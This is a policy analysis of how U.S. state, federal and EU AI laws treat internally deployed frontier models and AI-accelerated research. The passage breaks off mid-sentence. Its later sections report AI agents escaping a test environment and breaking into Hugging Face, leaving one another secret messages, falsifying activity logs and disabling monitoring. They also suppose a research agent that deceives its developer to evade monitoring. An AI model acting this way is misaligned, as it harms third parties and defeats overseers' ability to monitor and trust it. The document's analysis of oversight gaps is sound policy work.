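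New York's original test was based on compute spending instead of sales. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a "large developer" as one that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute to train such models. The definition applied without a wait for the next calendar year. Developer B's training run, which cost $140 million at $2 per chip-hour, would have made it a large developer.

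That version had its own gaps. It counted only each model's final training run, which left out experiments. It also priced that run at average cloud rates, so falling prices would have brought a run of 10^26 operations below $100 million. Developer C would have remained exempt. But for B, the 2026 amendments were a clear step backwards. They replaced the cost test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

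### Research spending as an alternative

The main alternative to revenue is a company's spending on AI research. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should regulate large AI developers as companies rather than their individual models. Banking law often works this way, because a bank's products change quickly and their safety depends on how the whole bank operates. Their sample text would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the prior calendar year or plans to in the current one.

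Part of their case concerns automated research. Suppose a company uses a model above the compute threshold to discover a much more efficient design, then trains a new model with that design below the threshold. A law that applies model by model would have to specify whether the new model is covered because the old one was, and whether that changes if people did half the work. A law that covers the company would not need to settle this.

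The words "plans to" would also remove most of the time lag. A regulator could check budgets and chip contracts for evidence of a plan, although a company might budget $990 million, just below the threshold, and then overspend in December.

Spending is harder to prove than revenue. Someone has to decide which salaries count as AI research spending, and what an hour on a company's own chips costs when they serve customers by day and run research agents at night. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that narrow rules, such as leaving out discarded work, let developers omit large parts of a project. It recommends counting all of a project's costs, using itemized accounts and reasonable estimates, except for work done only to reduce risks to society. That exception would give companies a reason to label ordinary research as safety work.

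A company might also split its spending among several firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related firms as one, and that such a scheme would be obvious because there are so few companies at the frontier.

The $1 billion line might cover B, depending on how much B spends on experiments. If its $140 million final run were a fifth of its spending on research compute for the year, B would spend about $700 million on that compute, and whether its total passed $1 billion would depend on salaries. If B trained at 10^27 operations, as the leading developers do, the final run alone would cost $1.4 billion. The San Francisco laboratory that Rojas describes would have to spend all its funding within one calendar year to qualify.

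The test probably wouldn't cover C. A final run of 5 × 10^25 operations costs about $70 million, so at the same proportions C would spend $350 million a year on compute. The test would cover C only if C spent far more on experiments, which compute thresholds miss. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous capabilities may one day spread to companies behind the frontier, and admit they have no very good answer for that case.

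Coverage also depends on whether a developer must pass both a spending test and a revenue test, or only one of them. The FRONTIER Act in the House counts a company as a large developer only if it passes both, so a laboratory with no sales is exempt however much it spends. Anthropic's June proposal requires only one, so it would cover a laboratory with no sales that passed the spending test and the compute threshold.

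Spending is a better coverage trigger than revenue for well-funded laboratories, but, like a yearly total of research compute, it doesn't measure acceleration.

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered developer could be required to report major new capabilities at regular intervals, including those of models still in training. Between reports, it might also have to disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability, such as adopting a new training method. If research sped up, the developer would make such decisions, and disclose them, more often, even if it released nothing. But the developer would be the first to judge whether a gain was "substantial", and many small improvements by AI agents could add up to a large gain without any single decision that it had to disclose.

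## Duties that begin when a model is released

Compute and revenue thresholds mostly determine which developers a law covers, while the release of a model often determines when those developers must act. But a company can use a model for its own research long before releasing it. OpenAI had GPT-4 available in-house six months before its public release, according to Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis from the research organization Apollo Research. At an acceleration factor of 3, a developer makes as much progress in six months as it would have made in 18 months at the old pace.

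Release is an easy trigger to administer because it has a date, outsiders can observe it, and a regulator can prove it in court without the company's records. It also works for risks from customers, who can't misuse a model until they have access to it. Kwon and Casper trace the trigger to product law, which is based on the assumption that a company develops a product before selling it and that the risks come from outside use. But a model that does research may have its greatest effect before anyone outside the company can use it. It may also run with fewer safeguards in-house, where some companies use "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. It may have permission to change code or start training runs.

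Suppose Developer A finishes Model 1 in January and runs it as a team of research agents. With their help, A finishes Model 2 in June and releases it in July, but never releases Model 1. Duties that begin at release then apply to Model 2 but not to Model 1, which did the research.

### Models and systems in EU law

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. A model is the trained network, while a system also includes the software around it, such as an interface and tools. The strictest safety duties for frontier developers apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk. Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act applies to anyone who places a system on the market or puts one into service. For general-purpose models, the article lists only placing them on the market.

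Under the Act, a company places a model on the market when it first supplies the model, paid or free, for distribution or use on the Union market "in the course of a commercial ...". It puts a system into service when it supplies the system to a user for first use, or "for own use in the Union". An American developer that gives its Paris office an internal research agent therefore seems to put a system into service. It is less clear whether the developer also places the underlying model on the market, because nobody outside the company receives it.

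Under Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, a model counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that guide courts in interpreting an EU law but do not bind anyone by themselves. Model 1 needs tools and access to computers to run experiments, so A's research agents are a system in this sense. If A uses them in the EU, it arguably places Model 1 on the market in January.

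The rest of the recital complicates this reading. It exempts a company's own model when the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But it adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". It then excludes models used solely for research, development and prototyping before they are placed on the market.

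The European Commission reads the exemption for internal processes narrowly. Its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, limits the exemption to models without systemic risk, so a model trained with more than 10^25 operations would not normally qualify. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also count a model as placed on the market if, for example, it is used in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others.

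### The research exemptions

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model or system before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. The exemption covers work done on a model but not the work that a model does. Company A's development of Model 2 from January to June is exempt, but Model 1 is already in use during those months. Pistillo therefore argues that Article 2(8) does not exempt internal deployment.

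Use and testing overlap because engineers learn what a model can do by giving it real research tasks. Kwon and Casper point out that the same activity can be both operational use and further development. A could therefore describe Model 1's first months as one long test, and a regulator might find it hard to say when the test ended.

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts to use for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A model that the company also sells, or that its lawyers also use, has more than one purpose. Recital 25 adds that any other system used for research remains subject to the Act. The exemption is therefore little help to a company whose research agents run on a general-purpose model that also does other work.

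The harder case is a model built only to do AI research. Pistillo argues that the Act distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research, and that work to improve a company's AI models is product-oriented. The Act defines neither term, so Pistillo draws an analogy to REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. REACH limits scientific research to controlled conditions and less than one tonne of a substance per year, and treats product development and production scale-up separately. By analogy, training a small model to study deceptive behavior would be scientific research, while finding ways to use chips more efficiently would be product-oriented.

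The analogy is reasonable, but a court could choose a different one. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, calls for a broad reading of scientific research that includes technological development and applied and privately funded research. Under that reading, much of the work that Model 1 does for A could count as scientific. Size is an uncertain guide too, since the Large Hadron Collider is an enormous scientific instrument, as Pistillo acknowledges. Purpose can also change. Research agents doing basic science might discover a new learning method, and the company might then build its next product on it.

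### Does EU law already cover internal use?

Pistillo calls the question open but concludes that internal deployment generally triggers the Act, with a narrow exception for purely scientific research. He adds two grounds for applying the Act that do not depend on how the provider supplies a system. The Act covers organizations in the Union that use AI systems, and it covers providers and users elsewhere if people in the Union use a system's output. An American company could therefore bring its research agents under the Act by sending their results to its European staff.

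Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies not to assume that the Act excludes models they keep in-house, and she considers the question especially important for recursive self-improvement. She wrote after OpenAI's models, including an internal-only research model, broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

This reply to the critics is strongest for a company like A, which sells AI models in Europe. A uses Model 1 to build the product it sells, so that work could well be "essential" to the product. If A trained Model 1 with more than 10^25 operations, the internal-process exemption would not apply in any case under the Commission's reading of Recital 97.

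The reply's main argument also has a weakness, because it depends on Recital 97, while the article itself applies to general-purpose models only when someone places them on the market. Pistillo argues that Recital 109 can't widen the research exemption because a recital can't override an article. A company could make much the same objection to his use of Recital 97. He can answer that Recital 97 only explains what placing on the market means, and the Court of Justice accepts recitals for that purpose, but the court would have to decide whether his reading goes beyond explanation.

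The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes research models and prototypes that are not yet on the market. If Model 1 falls within that exclusion, it isn't a general-purpose model, and the sentence about systemic risk doesn't apply to it. But if A placed Model 1 on the market by building it into a working research system, the exclusion ended then. The result depends on which provision a court applies first.

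Whether the Act applies also depends on location. A could run its agents on American servers for American staff and keep the agents' results away from its European offices. If A then sold Model 2 in Europe, someone might argue that Europeans were using the output of Model 1. That argument would stretch the word "output", which the Act illustrates with predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. Even if accepted, it would bring only the system within the Act's scope and leave open whether A had placed Model 1 on the Union market.

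EU law probably covers a company's internal use of a powerful model if the company sells AI in Europe and uses the model there. It is much less likely to cover a research laboratory with no products and no European operations. The European Commission states that its guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the guidelines show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, and a company with European customers would take a considerable risk by ignoring them.

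That risk became more concrete on August 2, 2026, when the Commission gained the power to evaluate models before release, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Its AI Office sent providers the first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

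### What is due before release

If the Act covers a model, some duties begin before release. The earliest is to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed the compute threshold. The Commission expects providers to estimate a model's compute before they start the large pretraining run, so for the 58-day training run described earlier, the notice would be due at least six weeks before the run ended.

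However, the notice contains little about the model. The provider must give its compute estimate to two significant figures and explain its method. It needs to describe the model's abilities only if it wants to argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission would learn that a large model was coming, but not that the company planned to use it for research.

A company might also dispute that it owes a notice for a model it does not plan to release. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is inconsistent on this point. One passage requires notice when a provider is "developing a model with systemic risk", while another refers to models "to be placed on the EU market". The Act's definition of a provider supports the narrower reading, since it covers a company that develops a general-purpose model and places it on the market.

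The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains the fuller duties. Developers that sign the voluntary code agree to manage risks throughout a model's life, which, under the Commission's guidelines, begins with the large pretraining run. The table shows when the main duties are due.

| Duty under the Code | When it applies |
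|---|---|
| Run lighter evaluations and reduce the risks they reveal | Throughout the model's life, at points the developer sets |
| Protect the model against theft | Throughout the model's life, until the developer publishes or deletes it |
| Proceed with development or use only if the risks are acceptable | Throughout the model's life |
| Report serious incidents | Within 2 to 15 days of learning of the model's involvement, depending on the harm |
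| Confirm a safety framework | Within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before market placement |
| Complete a full assessment of systemic risks | At least before market placement |
| Give the AI Office a detailed Model Report | By market placement |
| Update the Model Report | After material changes, and usually every six months for the developer's most capable models on the market |

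Regulators would learn the most about accelerating research from the Model Report, in which the developer must describe how it has used the model to develop other models and which techniques it plans to use over the next six months, including help from other AI systems. The developer must also report some major technical advances, such as new designs that make training much more efficient. But the report isn't due until the developer places the model on the market, and a developer acting in good faith may send an interim version and deliver the full one up to 15 business days late.

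If "the market" means outside customers, the AI Office never receives a Model Report on Model 1. The report on Model 2 must explain how A developed Model 2, so the office might learn something about Model 1 from it, but only after the six months of research have ended. Kwon and Casper observe that, for internal models, regulators would mainly receive the safety framework, which describes a company's procedures in general terms. If Pistillo's reading of market placement is right, A must deliver the report on Model 1 when it starts using the model.

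### In-house use and the pace of research

Even on Pistillo's reading, A's duties for Model 1 begin because A uses the model, not because the model speeds up research. If Model 1 raised the acceleration factor to only 1.2, A would owe the same notice and Model Report as at a factor of 3. The reply therefore works well against the strong form of the criticism, that the law never applies to such a company, but poorly against the weaker form.

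Parts of the Code indirectly cover an acceleration of AI research. The Code requires a developer to reassess its safety framework if it has reasonable grounds to think the framework is no longer adequate. One example in the Code is a material change in how the company develops models that could foreseeably make the risks unacceptable. Handing most research to AI agents might be such a change. The developer must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk its models have reached. If research sped up, an honest developer would move those estimated dates earlier and send the AI Office an updated framework.

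So acceleration does make some difference for companies that have signed the Code. But the developer decides whether a change is material and makes its own forecasts. A company could also bring its forecast dates forward because it had bought more chips, and an earlier date would not by itself impose a stricter duty. The six-month interval between Model Reports has the same weakness as California's yearly framework review.

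### "Outside the custody of the developer"

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a U.S. Senate bill, separates development from release more sharply. It defines "deploy" as releasing, selling or otherwise providing access to a system "outside the custody of the developer". Its ban on deploying a system without taking part in the testing program would therefore never apply to Model 1, however much research the model did.

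The bill does not define custody. A developer that ran its model in a rented data center would probably still have custody if it controlled access. It is less clear whether the developer would still have custody if it gave the model to a sister company, or let an outside contractor use it on the developer's own computers. A group of related companies might claim that a model had never left the developer's custody, even though several of them used it.

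The bill's duty to take part in the program can begin before release, when a developer takes steps to start a training run. But the developer must hand over code, training data or the model itself only "on request". Kwon and Casper argue that the power to request these is circular, because officials need to know which companies the law covers before they can ask for the information that would show whether it covers them. A company could ignore the program for years unless an employee reported it or it released a model.

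The circularity objection is weaker for famous companies and is a serious problem mainly for developers that have escaped public notice. Officials already know that OpenAI exists, and they could send a request to a well-funded laboratory such as SSI without inside information. They might not know about a particular model, but the bill lets them request information necessary to carry out the program, so they could ask a developer to list every system it had trained above 10^26 operations.

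A registration rule would help with those developers. New York's disclosure statement, which large frontier developers must renew every two years, will serve this purpose, although it does not show which models they use in-house. The federal bill has no such rule, though it requires the Secretary of Energy to propose ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing continuously. This monitoring could help officials find an unknown developer, but Congress would have to enact the proposals first.

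### Transparency reports in the states

California and New York define deployment as making a frontier model available to a third party, as Kwon and Casper note. A developer must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a new frontier model in this sense. In the example, A would publish a report on Model 2 in July and nothing on Model 1. If A used three unreleased models in turn before releasing a fourth, it would still publish only one report.

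Officials still receive large developers' confidential summaries about internal use, but customers, outside researchers and competitors rely on public reports. A company that wanted to hide its progress could delay a release, although doing so would also delay income from the new model.

Such reports still serve their original purpose of informing customers about a model's intended uses and limits, and customers don't need reports on models that nobody can buy. Requiring a public report on every internal model would also reveal research plans to competitors and thieves. A confidential report to a regulator would avoid much of that harm, but the law would have to tie its due date to some event other than release.

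### Release duties for developers A, B and C

Developer A has duties under all of these release rules, but faster research adds to those duties only if A releases more models or materially changes existing ones. The state reports still don't cover Model 1, and how EU law treats it depends on where and how A uses it.

Developer B releases nothing, so it doesn't have to produce state transparency reports. The federal ban on deployment would not affect it either, although it might have to take part in the federal testing program. In Europe, B can argue that its internal work isn't essential to any product or service for others, since it offers none. It can also claim the scientific research exemption more plausibly than A, although a training run of 10^26 operations is much larger than laboratory-scale work. If B works entirely outside the EU, the Act probably does not apply.

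The Commission would also have little leverage over B. Blocking B's access to the European market would not reduce its revenue while it had nothing to sell. A fine based on turnover would be zero, so the maximum fine would be €15 million, a small fraction of the $140 million B spent on its training run.

Developer C is below the American compute thresholds, so only European law might apply to it, and whether that law covers internal use is as uncertain for C as it is for B. If C's methods improved enough to train an equally capable model with less than 10^25 operations, C would no longer even have to submit the compute notice. The Commission could still designate the model as a systemic risk, but it would first have to find out about the model, which nobody outside C would have used.

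## Internal-use clauses in the state laws

Besides release triggers, the California and New York laws contain clauses about frontier models that a company uses but never sells, such as Model 1, the research model that Developer A kept in-house. These clauses are the best evidence against the strong form of the criticism, because they apply to the leading developers and cover the kind of use that speeds up research. But they address the harm a model might do and leave most of the judgments to the developer.

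### What the clauses require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that covers ten subjects. One is how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight. Another is how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally". The framework must also describe how the developer protects unreleased models from theft or tampering.

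SB 53 sets no standards or methods for a framework, so the company chooses what to write on each subject, but it must follow the framework it publishes (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026.

New York's amended act, *A. 9449*, repeats most of California's wording. The table shows where the two laws differ on internal use.

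| Subject | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" each subject | Describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject |
| Summaries of risk assessments on internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the state office accepts |
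| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovering it | Within 72 hours of determining, or having good reason to believe, that it happened |
| Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours, to a suitable authority | Same |
| Sharing within government | The sharing clause lists incident reports and staff reports, but not the summaries | The office may pass on incident reports and summaries |

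The two rules on summaries differ in a way that could matter, although Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) treats them as the same. If A wanted to report every six months, it could tell California so in writing and defend the schedule as reasonable if anyone objected, but New York would have to agree to the schedule first.

The state laws' limits on sharing internal-use assessments also matter, because a state emergency office has little power over AI research. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) criticizes these limits, since the federal government would take the lead on any serious threat to national security.

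Developer B, which is below the revenue line, is exempt from most of these rules even though it uses its models only in-house.

### What counts as extensive use

Neither law defines "extensively". Kwon and Casper point out that the word could refer to how long or how much a company uses a model, how closely it connects the model to other systems, or how far it relies on the results. Suppose A runs 50 copies of Model 1 in January, 500 in February and 10,000 in April. A could argue that extensive use began only in April, while a regulator might say it began in February.

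Courts must interpret SB 53 liberally to serve its purposes, which favors the earlier date. But A could settle the question itself by writing a definition into its framework, such as more than 5,000 copies for a month. A would then have to follow that definition, even if it was generous to A.

The missing definition matters less than critics suggest, because the word appears only in the clause about reviewing risks before a decision. The duties to manage risks from internal use and to send summaries don't have that qualifier, so A couldn't escape them by describing its use of Model 1 as light.

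Changes after the review are a bigger problem. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day in February, with further training, new tools and new ways of working. By March its abilities may have changed a great deal, though the company can describe each step as immaterial. Small improvements can compound into a large change. If each one speeds up research by 2%, 47 of them raise the acceleration factor from 1.2 to just over 3, which takes less than a year at one improvement a week.

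The law restricts internal models even less than this example suggests. A framework must explain when a model is "substantially modified" enough to need a new transparency report, but those reports are required only on release, so A could rebuild Model 1 completely without having to publish one. A would have to review the risks again only if its framework required it, or if the result was a new model that A was deciding whether to use extensively.

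### Why faster research is not a reportable event

Both laws define catastrophic risk by its results. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm in one of these ways:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
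- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

A rise in A's acceleration factor from 1.2 to 3 is none of these things. The laws also don't count other possible effects of rapid progress, such as giving governments less time to prepare. If A's rivals fell behind and lost $100 billion in market value as a result, that wouldn't count either, because both laws exclude losses in equity value.

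Acceleration can still matter under the state laws as a cause of the listed harms, so critics who say these laws ignore automated research are wrong. The definition covers risks from a model's "development" and "use" as well as its release. If A foresaw that its research agents might escape its control, or might soon build a successor that could help make a weapon, it would have to manage that risk as its framework described and send the state a summary of any assessment it made.

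The phrase "any assessment" is the weak point, since neither law sets minimum requirements for an assessment. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company whose reporting duties depend on its own assessments has a reason to skip them or make them less rigorous. The framework limits this incentive, because A must explain in it how it assesses internal risks and then follow that description. But A could satisfy that rule with a framework that doesn't require it to assess how much faster the research has become.

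### A year at Developer A

Suppose A's acceleration factor rises steadily from 1.2 at the start of 2027 to 3 at the end. As before, A starts using Model 1 in January and releases Model 2 in July. It sends its summaries at the default interval. In September, A discovers that a research agent has deceived the company to evade monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

| Date in 2027 | Factor | Duty | What triggers it | Does acceleration cause it? |
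|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1 | 1.2 | Have a disclosure statement on file in New York | The act takes effect | No |
| Mid-January | 1.3 | Review risks before using Model 1 extensively | A's decision to use the model | No |
| March 31 | 1.6 | Send summaries on internal use | The calendar | No |
| June 30 | 2.1 | Send summaries on internal use | The calendar | No |
| Mid-July | 2.2 | Publish a transparency report on Model 2 | Release | Only by bringing the release forward |
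| September 13 and 25 | 2.5 | Report the incident to New York, then California | The agent's deception on September 10 | No |
| September 30 | 2.5 | Send summaries on internal use | The calendar | No |
| December 31 | 3.0 | Send summaries and finish the yearly framework review | The calendar | No |

The strong form of the criticism is wrong about A, which has duties throughout the year. The weaker form is much more accurate, because every duty in the table would also exist if the factor stayed at 1.2. Model 2 might then arrive later, though, and the incident might never happen.

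Each summary also has to cover more progress than the last. In the first quarter, A makes as much progress as it would have made in about 4.3 months at the old pace. In the fourth quarter it makes 8.3 months' worth, but still sends each state one summary. An official who compared all four summaries might notice that research agents had become more important. But A wouldn't have to estimate or even mention its acceleration factor unless the estimate was part of a risk assessment.

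A's own framework could change this result. Suppose A had promised to stop and reassess its risks, with outside help, once its factor passed 2. That would happen around June 11, and A would then have a legal duty to do so only because its research had sped up. The state could fine A for breaking the promise. Even the weaker form of the claim would therefore be false for a company with such a framework.

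A trigger of this kind lasts only as long as the company wants it to. If A decided in May to remove the promise, it would have to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, but it wouldn't need anyone's permission. The publicity might discourage A. A competitor that had never made the promise would have no such duty, so the law would be stricter for more cautious companies.

### Kwon and Casper's comparison of four frameworks

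In their January 2026 study, Kwon and Casper compare the California and New York clauses with the EU's rules and the federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They check whether each text applies to a system used only by its developer, how it deals with changes to that system, and what regulators can learn about it, and they find gaps in all four.

| Framework | Does it cover internal use? | How does it deal with changes? | What can regulators learn? |
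|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Probably, with an exemption for purely scientific research | Developers reassess after material changes, but decide what is material | General frameworks and serious incidents; detailed reports only when a model reaches the market |
| California SB 53 | Yes, but "extensively" has no definition | Summaries every three months and a yearly framework review | Summaries without the underlying data |
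| New York RAISE Act | Yes, with the same missing definition, for models with a link to New York | Same as California | Same as California, plus a register of developers |
| Federal bill | It covers developers broadly, but the authors see no means of enforcement before release | Yearly updates to Congress | Code, data and models on request, if officials know whom to ask |

The paper argues that fixed reporting dates suit released products better than internal systems. Customers want stable versions, so companies have a reason to update public models in distinct steps. Inside the company, engineers can retrain a model every day, connect it to other models, or split it into several variants, and an assessment of the original may provide little information about the resulting systems.

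They also contrast AI with other dangerous industries. The U.S. nuclear regulator has inspectors at power plants, and drug companies must submit trial plans before testing a drug on people. An AI regulator in California gets the company's own summary and has no way to check it.

The study analyzes legal texts, so it can show what the wording allows but not what companies do. It also overstates the importance of the missing definition of "extensively". But its criticism of the summaries is sound, and neither state has since given its officials access to the data behind them.

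Kwon and Casper suggest that duties could depend on what a system does rather than on what the company calls it. A law could test whether the company relies on the system for consequential work, gives it access to sensitive infrastructure, or runs it with fewer safeguards. An investigator could check these facts more easily than whether use was "extensive", though regulators would still depend on the company to report them. This test would cover A's research agents from early in the year, but it wouldn't distinguish a factor of 1.2 from a factor of 3 unless it also measured how much work the agents did.

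### Registration and audits

New York's disclosure statement identifies the developer, its offices, its main owners and three contacts. It must also include any other information the state office requires, and the developer must renew it early if that information changes materially.

The office could therefore ask large developers what share of their research is done by AI agents. If A answered 20% in January and the share reached 70% by August, A would probably have to file a new statement, even though the regular renewal wasn't due until 2029. This is the closest thing to an acceleration trigger in existing state laws. New York may not need a new law to try it, though the statute doesn't require the office to ask, and A could dispute how to measure the share.

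Illinois will require a yearly independent audit starting in 2028, which is an improvement on a summary that nobody can verify. How much the audit reveals about research acceleration will depend on what the auditor examines. An auditor who only compared A's conduct with its framework could give A a clean report while A's factor tripled.

California has no equivalent. Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that neither of the state's two recent AI auditing laws requires developers to undergo an audit. One creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors, and the other requires AI auditors to register from 2029. In September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend whether California should make verification mandatory, base auditors inside companies and widen incident reporting.

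The lack of checks is a particular problem for SB 53, which California's own advisers describe as "trust but verify". In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out the law, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend it as a way to gather evidence for later policy. They argue that companies have most of the technical expertise and should design their own safety practices, while government bodies check the results. But they conclude that California must build up its capacity to evaluate models, make sure it hears enough about serious incidents, and respond to possible recursive self-improvement. They therefore treat the automation of AI research as a problem the state has yet to solve.

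### The Hugging Face incident

The incident rules had their first public test in July 2026. During an internal evaluation of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents left their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Arnold and Llerena, the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model, and OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards for the evaluation.

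OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in on July 21, but it may have had no legal duty to. The California, New York and Illinois laws all define a "critical safety incident" as death or injury caused by theft of a model, tampering with it or loss of control over it, or any harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. Nobody died or was injured in the break-in, and the damage was far below the $1 billion threshold for a catastrophic risk.

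The only other category requires no harm but has several conditions. A model must use deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behavior, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought in July that the incident might meet some of these conditions but doubted it met them all. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skills, not to provoke an attack on a real company. But it wasn't clear that the agents had tried to deceive anyone, or that a break-in with limited damage showed a greater risk of mass harm.

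A deputy director of California's emergency office testified at a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Later that month, outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs. These findings considerably strengthen the case for deception, but whether the hack met the condition about catastrophic risk remains open to dispute.

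The state would have learned little from a mandatory report in any case. The laws require the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, adds that the laws don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the company must keep. The outside investigators learned more, but only because OpenAI gave them access. They agreed to study an 18-day period and not to judge whether the company's safeguards had worked.

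OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and later served OpenAI with a subpoena (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). He sued on November 16, claiming that OpenAI had misled the public about safety, knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards, and become a "public nuisance" under state law (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI responded that the suit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it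 has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

A public nuisance claim doesn't depend on SB 53's compute threshold or its definition of an incident, so the suit shows that general law can apply to internal AI use that a specialized statute doesn't cover. But the claim requires a danger or harm to the public. Bonta would have had a much weaker case if the same agents had stayed inside OpenAI and tripled the speed of its research.

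Another episode in the lawsuit is closer to ordinary research work. Bonta cites OpenAI's statement in early October that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If this happened during real work and not a test, it fits the deception category better than the Hugging Face break-in does. OpenAI might still argue that the agents deceived no one or that the episode didn't show a materially greater catastrophic risk. Even if SB 53 required a report, the reason would be that the agents had undermined oversight, whether or not they had sped up any research.

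Hugging Face, the victim of the break-in, detected and stopped it days before OpenAI connected the intrusion with its own testing, according to KQED. Research acceleration inside a company would not come to light this way, because it has no outside victim to notice it.

Arnold and Llerena propose wider reporting that would partly solve this problem. Companies would have to report events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in dangerous fields, or that expose safety and security failures, even if nobody was harmed. They also want regular reports on unreleased models and would let an agency adjust the rules as it learns. A sudden jump in research speed could count as unexpected under such a law. But a company that had planned for its research to triple in speed, and had told its investors so, could argue that the jump was expected.

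## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

Since compute, revenue and release all track the pace of research poorly, legislators could base a trigger on the pace itself, for example by requiring a developer to act once its acceleration factor passed 2. This would answer the weaker form of the criticism, because only faster research would trigger the duty. But the factor would have to be measured, and for the one company that outsiders have studied closely, some estimates are above 2 and others are below it.

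### From faster tasks to faster progress

It is much easier to time a task than to measure progress, so many estimates start with tasks. Amdahl's law gives one way to convert them. If AI makes 70% of the work ten times faster, the whole goes

1 / (0.3 + 0.7/10) ≈ 2.7

times faster. Even if AI did that 70% instantly, the remaining 30% would limit the gain to 3.3. The formula assumes that every project needs the same mix of tasks, so nobody can make up for a slow step by doing more of a fast one.

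Economists often use a Cobb-Douglas function instead, which multiplies the inputs together after raising each to a power:

progress = labor^a × compute^(1 − a).

If labor and compute matter equally, a is one half, and ten times the labor with the same compute gives 10^0.5, or about 3.2, times the progress. This assumes that one input can partly replace the other. For example, researchers who are short of chips might plan each experiment more carefully. The function therefore puts no limit on progress as labor grows, even if compute stays fixed. A hundred times the labor would give ten times the progress, which is hard to believe if the work still has to wait for training runs to finish.

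Even for modest gains, the estimated increase in productivity depends on the formula used. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, a Cobb-Douglas function implies that they are now 8^0.5, or 2.8, times as productive. Amdahl's law gives only 1.8 for an eightfold speedup of the same half. Kwa argues that the data rule out Amdahl's assumption that every project needs coding and other work in a fixed ratio. Under that assumption, total code could at most have doubled, because the other work would have limited it.

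The extra code may be worth less, however. AI tends to write more lines for the same function, and researchers now build tools they would never have bothered to write by hand. A rough correction for wordiness lowers Kwa's estimate to around 2. He settles on about 2.5, but some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions.

A researcher who works 2.5 times faster still doesn't make AI progress 2.5 times faster, because experiments need chips and some progress comes simply from larger training runs. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a formula that takes account of both. It gives labor an exponent of 0.55 in the search for better methods, and attributes two-thirds of AI progress to those methods and one-third to larger runs, which AI help leaves unchanged:

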